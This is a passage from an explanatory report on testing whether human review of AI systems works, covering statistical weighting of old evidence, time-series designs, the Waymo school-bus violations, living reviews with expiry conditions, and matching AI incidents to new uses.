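If *w* is a quarter, the 20 old cases count as five, and the estimate is 8.5/13, or 65 per cent. Bayesian statisticians call this device a "power prior".

The choice of *w* needs a justification, because it can move the answer by almost 30 percentage points. The best source is the record of earlier updates. If catch rates typically move by *τ* when the model changes, and *s* is the standard error of the old rate (its likely sampling error), a reasonable weight is

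*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *τ*²).

For 20 cases and a catch rate of around 80 per cent, *s* is about 9 percentage points. If past updates moved the rate by about 15 points, *w* is roughly a quarter. The formula also limits how much old cases can count, however many there are. With the same 15 points, even 2,000 old cases would count for only about seven new ones, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the old rate but doesn't show how far the update has moved it.

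An agency with no record of past updates can look at what the update changed. It could run the new model on the old cases and see which errors recur. If 5 of the 20 do, the agency has a case for keeping those 5 and dropping the rest, provided the reviewers have not changed. An update that altered only the wording of letters to claimants would justify a weight close to 1.

The results themselves give some reason to doubt full pooling. If the catch rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. But an analyst who chooses *w* after seeing the results can get the answer she wants, so she should fix *w*, or at least the rule for choosing it, before the new cases arrive.

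Often the exact weight does not matter. Suppose the agency will drop another safeguard only if reviewers catch at least 70 per cent of errors. The estimate reaches 70 per cent when *w* is 0.4, so the staff need only agree on whether an old case is worth at least 40 per cent of a new one. They might do better to collect more cases, since four catches in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

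### Testing a claim in use

An agency can learn most from a deployment if it writes down its predictions before it starts. The agency where 20 per cent of reviewers are trained should record the overall reduction in harm it predicts (20 per cent), the reductions it expects from trained reviewers (60 per cent) and untrained reviewers (10 per cent), and the result that would make it give up the claim.

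Suppose harm then falls by only 12 per cent. Trained reviewers may have reduced harm by the expected 60 per cent and untrained ones by nothing (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 0), or untrained reviewers may have reduced it by the expected 10 per cent and trained ones by only 20 (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10). The agency should train more people in the first case and find out what is wrong with its training in the second. It can tell which case it is in only if it recorded each group's results separately.

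Few organisations keep the necessary records. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review of systems that advise doctors, found that only 2 of its 11 studies specified in advance how they would monitor harm. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* recommends logging each model version and recording whether a human reviewer detected an error before it affected a patient. These records would provide much of the data needed to test human review.

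If the agency introduces review in stages and draws the order by lot, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without review. Researchers can also use a staggered start that nobody randomised. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies programmers who began using AI tools in different months. It compares each programmer's output before and after starting, then subtracts the change over the same months among programmers whose use of AI did not change. This method would mislead an agency whose worst offices adopted review first because they were in crisis, since those offices might have recovered anyway.

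A new system can also run at first without showing its output to users. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes deployments in which evaluators check a model's output before any clinician sees it. A benefits agency could do this for a month while its officers decide cases unaided. It would then know how many errors the system makes and how many wrong decisions officers make without its suggestions.

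If every office has to start on the same day, the agency can use an interrupted time series. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) explains why this improves on a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose wrong penalties per 1,000 claimants were 60, 56, 52, 48, 44 and 40 in the six months before review, and 36, 32, 28, 24, 20 and 16 in the six months after. The number fell by four a month throughout, so review made no difference compared with the trend, even though the average fell from 50 to 26.

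The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, but this trend would reach zero four months later. Researchers can also mistake the effect of anything else that happened in the same month for the effect of review. The method also needs a clear starting date, which was difficult to choose in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) because the platform had tested its AI writing tool before the full launch. The study used the start of testing as the interruption, partly because waiting for the launch would have left a six-month gap in the comparison.

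### A software fix for school buses

In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo changed the software, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether the change was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the violations happened after Waymo said every affected vehicle had the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) gives the date for the fix as 17 November 2025. It adds that the total count is not public and that opening an inquiry is not a finding against Waymo.

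The published evidence compares violations before and after the fix, but it gives no trend and no count of how often the cars met a stopped bus. Most of the violations could come after the fix even if it worked fairly well. For example, if there were 10 violations a month for three months before the fix and 5 a month for eight months after it, 40 of the 70 would come after it, although the rate had halved.

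Austin's figures are more detailed because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports 19 violations in the school year by early December and at least 22 later. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports 24 by mid-January. Waymo had told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and five violations followed in the next two weeks.

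If the later additions to the count were new violations, at most 14 of the 24 came before that letter and at least 10 came after it. Assuming the school term began in mid-August and holidays took up three weeks, the rate was a little over one a week in both periods. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest improvement. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, which could be true despite the similar weekly rates if its cars were meeting more buses. Some of the first five violations may also have happened while the fix was still reaching the fleet.

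Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, so a later change may have worked where the November fix did not. To find out, NHTSA would need monthly violations, the number of encounters with stopped buses, and the date of each software version. Austin's cameras also record human drivers, who now pass the city's buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year and could serve as a comparison group. A change in bus routes or camera coverage should affect both groups' violation counts, whereas a software fix should affect only Waymo's.

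At least one violation after the fix involved human review. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes federal crash investigators' preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had waited for a person who could have kept the car stopped. Whether the other support factors were present depends on what the worker could see and how long they had to look. Another change to how the car detects buses might not prevent a repeat, so counting every violation as a software failure would lead to the wrong remedy.

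### Living reviews and expiry conditions

In a living review, researchers search for new studies on a fixed schedule and revise their conclusions when necessary. Medical researchers use this method where evidence changes quickly. Researchers reviewing a claim about an AI safety measure would date each version, list the models and settings it covers, and say in advance what kind of result would change the conclusion.

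Frequent updates to a living review create a risk of false alarms. If reviewers test a true claim every month on new data, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. They therefore need a stricter test than they would for a single study. A living review also cannot be more current than the studies it collects, so it suits claims about mechanisms better than claims about catch rates for the latest model.

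An organisation that relies on a claim should decide beforehand what would lead it to re-examine that claim. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a proposal for research ethics boards, recommends that monitoring plans set thresholds for intervention and specify who must act on the results. It also recommends assessing whether any material change to a model's behaviour, training data or intended function requires a new review. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends written criteria for suspending a system.

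A fall in checking is harder to notice than a new model, so the agency has to look for it. It could plant 20 known errors in its officers' work each month and re-examine the claim if they catch fewer than 15. If officers normally catch 90 per cent, this test will give a false alarm in about 1 per cent of months. If their catch rate drops to 50 per cent, the test will detect it in 98 per cent of months. It would detect a drop to 70 per cent in only 58 per cent of months, but would probably do so within two or three months. The agency must remove the planted errors before they reach a claimant.

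*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI. This takes less effort than planting errors, but the override rate, like Claude Code's approval rate, is weak evidence by itself, so a fall in overrides is only a reason to investigate.

With support factors and an expiry condition, the draft regularity about human review would read:

> This regularity applies to systems that use administrative records to propose penalties against benefit claimants (S). Requiring an officer to decide each case before the penalty takes effect (I) tends to lower the share of wrong penalties (O) if the software waits for the decision and the officer has evidence the system did not use, time to read it, freedom to refuse the penalty, and regular reports of the errors they missed (C). The officer compares the system's finding with the extra evidence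 and rejects the finding where the two conflict (M). Support for this regularity comes from Michigan in 2013–2015 and Australia in 2022–2024 (T). The claim lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the system gets a new model or officers open the extra evidence in fewer than 80 per cent of cases, and it must then be tested again.

The condition about missed errors has the weakest support because it comes from an experiment with programmers, not from a benefit office. The 80 per cent and the 12 months are placeholders, and each agency would have to choose its own values. In the earlier example of an improved model, the benefit disappeared once users checked fewer than 49 per cent of outputs. A trigger should be well above such a break-even point to give the agency time to respond.

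This claim has already expired under its own terms. An agency that deploys a new system today can use the claim to decide what to build and measure, but not as evidence that the agency's own review works.

### Matching past incidents to present uses

An incident elsewhere can also be a reason to look again, if the organisation hears about it and recognises that it is relevant. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a way to automate the search for relevant incidents using the AI Incident Database. Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database, developed the method. Kornilova works there, and the authors say the company did not pay for the post.

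They match incidents to a new deployment by intended use, because searching by product or vendor works badly. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most instructive incident for a given use may involve a different model. A language model reads each incident report and writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before deployment. It writes a similar statement for each system in a company's inventory. Software then converts the statements into numerical representations of their meaning and looks for pairs that are close together. A company that plans to offer programmers live code suggestions could find an incident in which another firm's tool produced unlicensed code, even if the two descriptions have few words in common.

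The search can run again whenever the database or the inventory changes, which Kornilova and colleagues prefer to a single manual review. It also works with whatever a company is willing to disclose. But incident reports mostly describe failures and contain little about what a system was for, so the language model has to infer the purpose, and Kornilova and colleagues warn that it may misrepresent it. They report no figures on how often the matches are useful. In a separate project, the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that machine and human severity ratings differed by one or two points in roughly 20 per cent of the incidents spot-checked.

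Usefulness is also hard to score because no editor has decided which incidents should worry a particular company. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes software for a simpler task, matching new reports to known incidents, where researchers can check the answers against editors' decisions.

A match shows that two systems have similar purposes. It does not show whether they would fail for the same reason, whether the same safety measure would work in both, or how likely a failure is. Michigan's program and the Australian job-seeker software would probably match, since both were meant to penalise benefit claimants who broke the rules. But Michigan's program averaged people's wages, while the Australian software ignored a change in the law, so giving officers payslips would not have helped in the Australian case.

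Finding no match also proves little, because the database depends so heavily on media coverage. Matching by purpose can also overlook incidents with the same causal structure. In both the Australian and Waymo cases, a person answered one narrow question, about a job seeker's excuse in the first and a bus in the second, and an automated system acted on the answer. A benefits agency could learn something from the Waymo case about how much to let software do based on a single reply, but a search for systems with a similar purpose would be unlikely to find that case.
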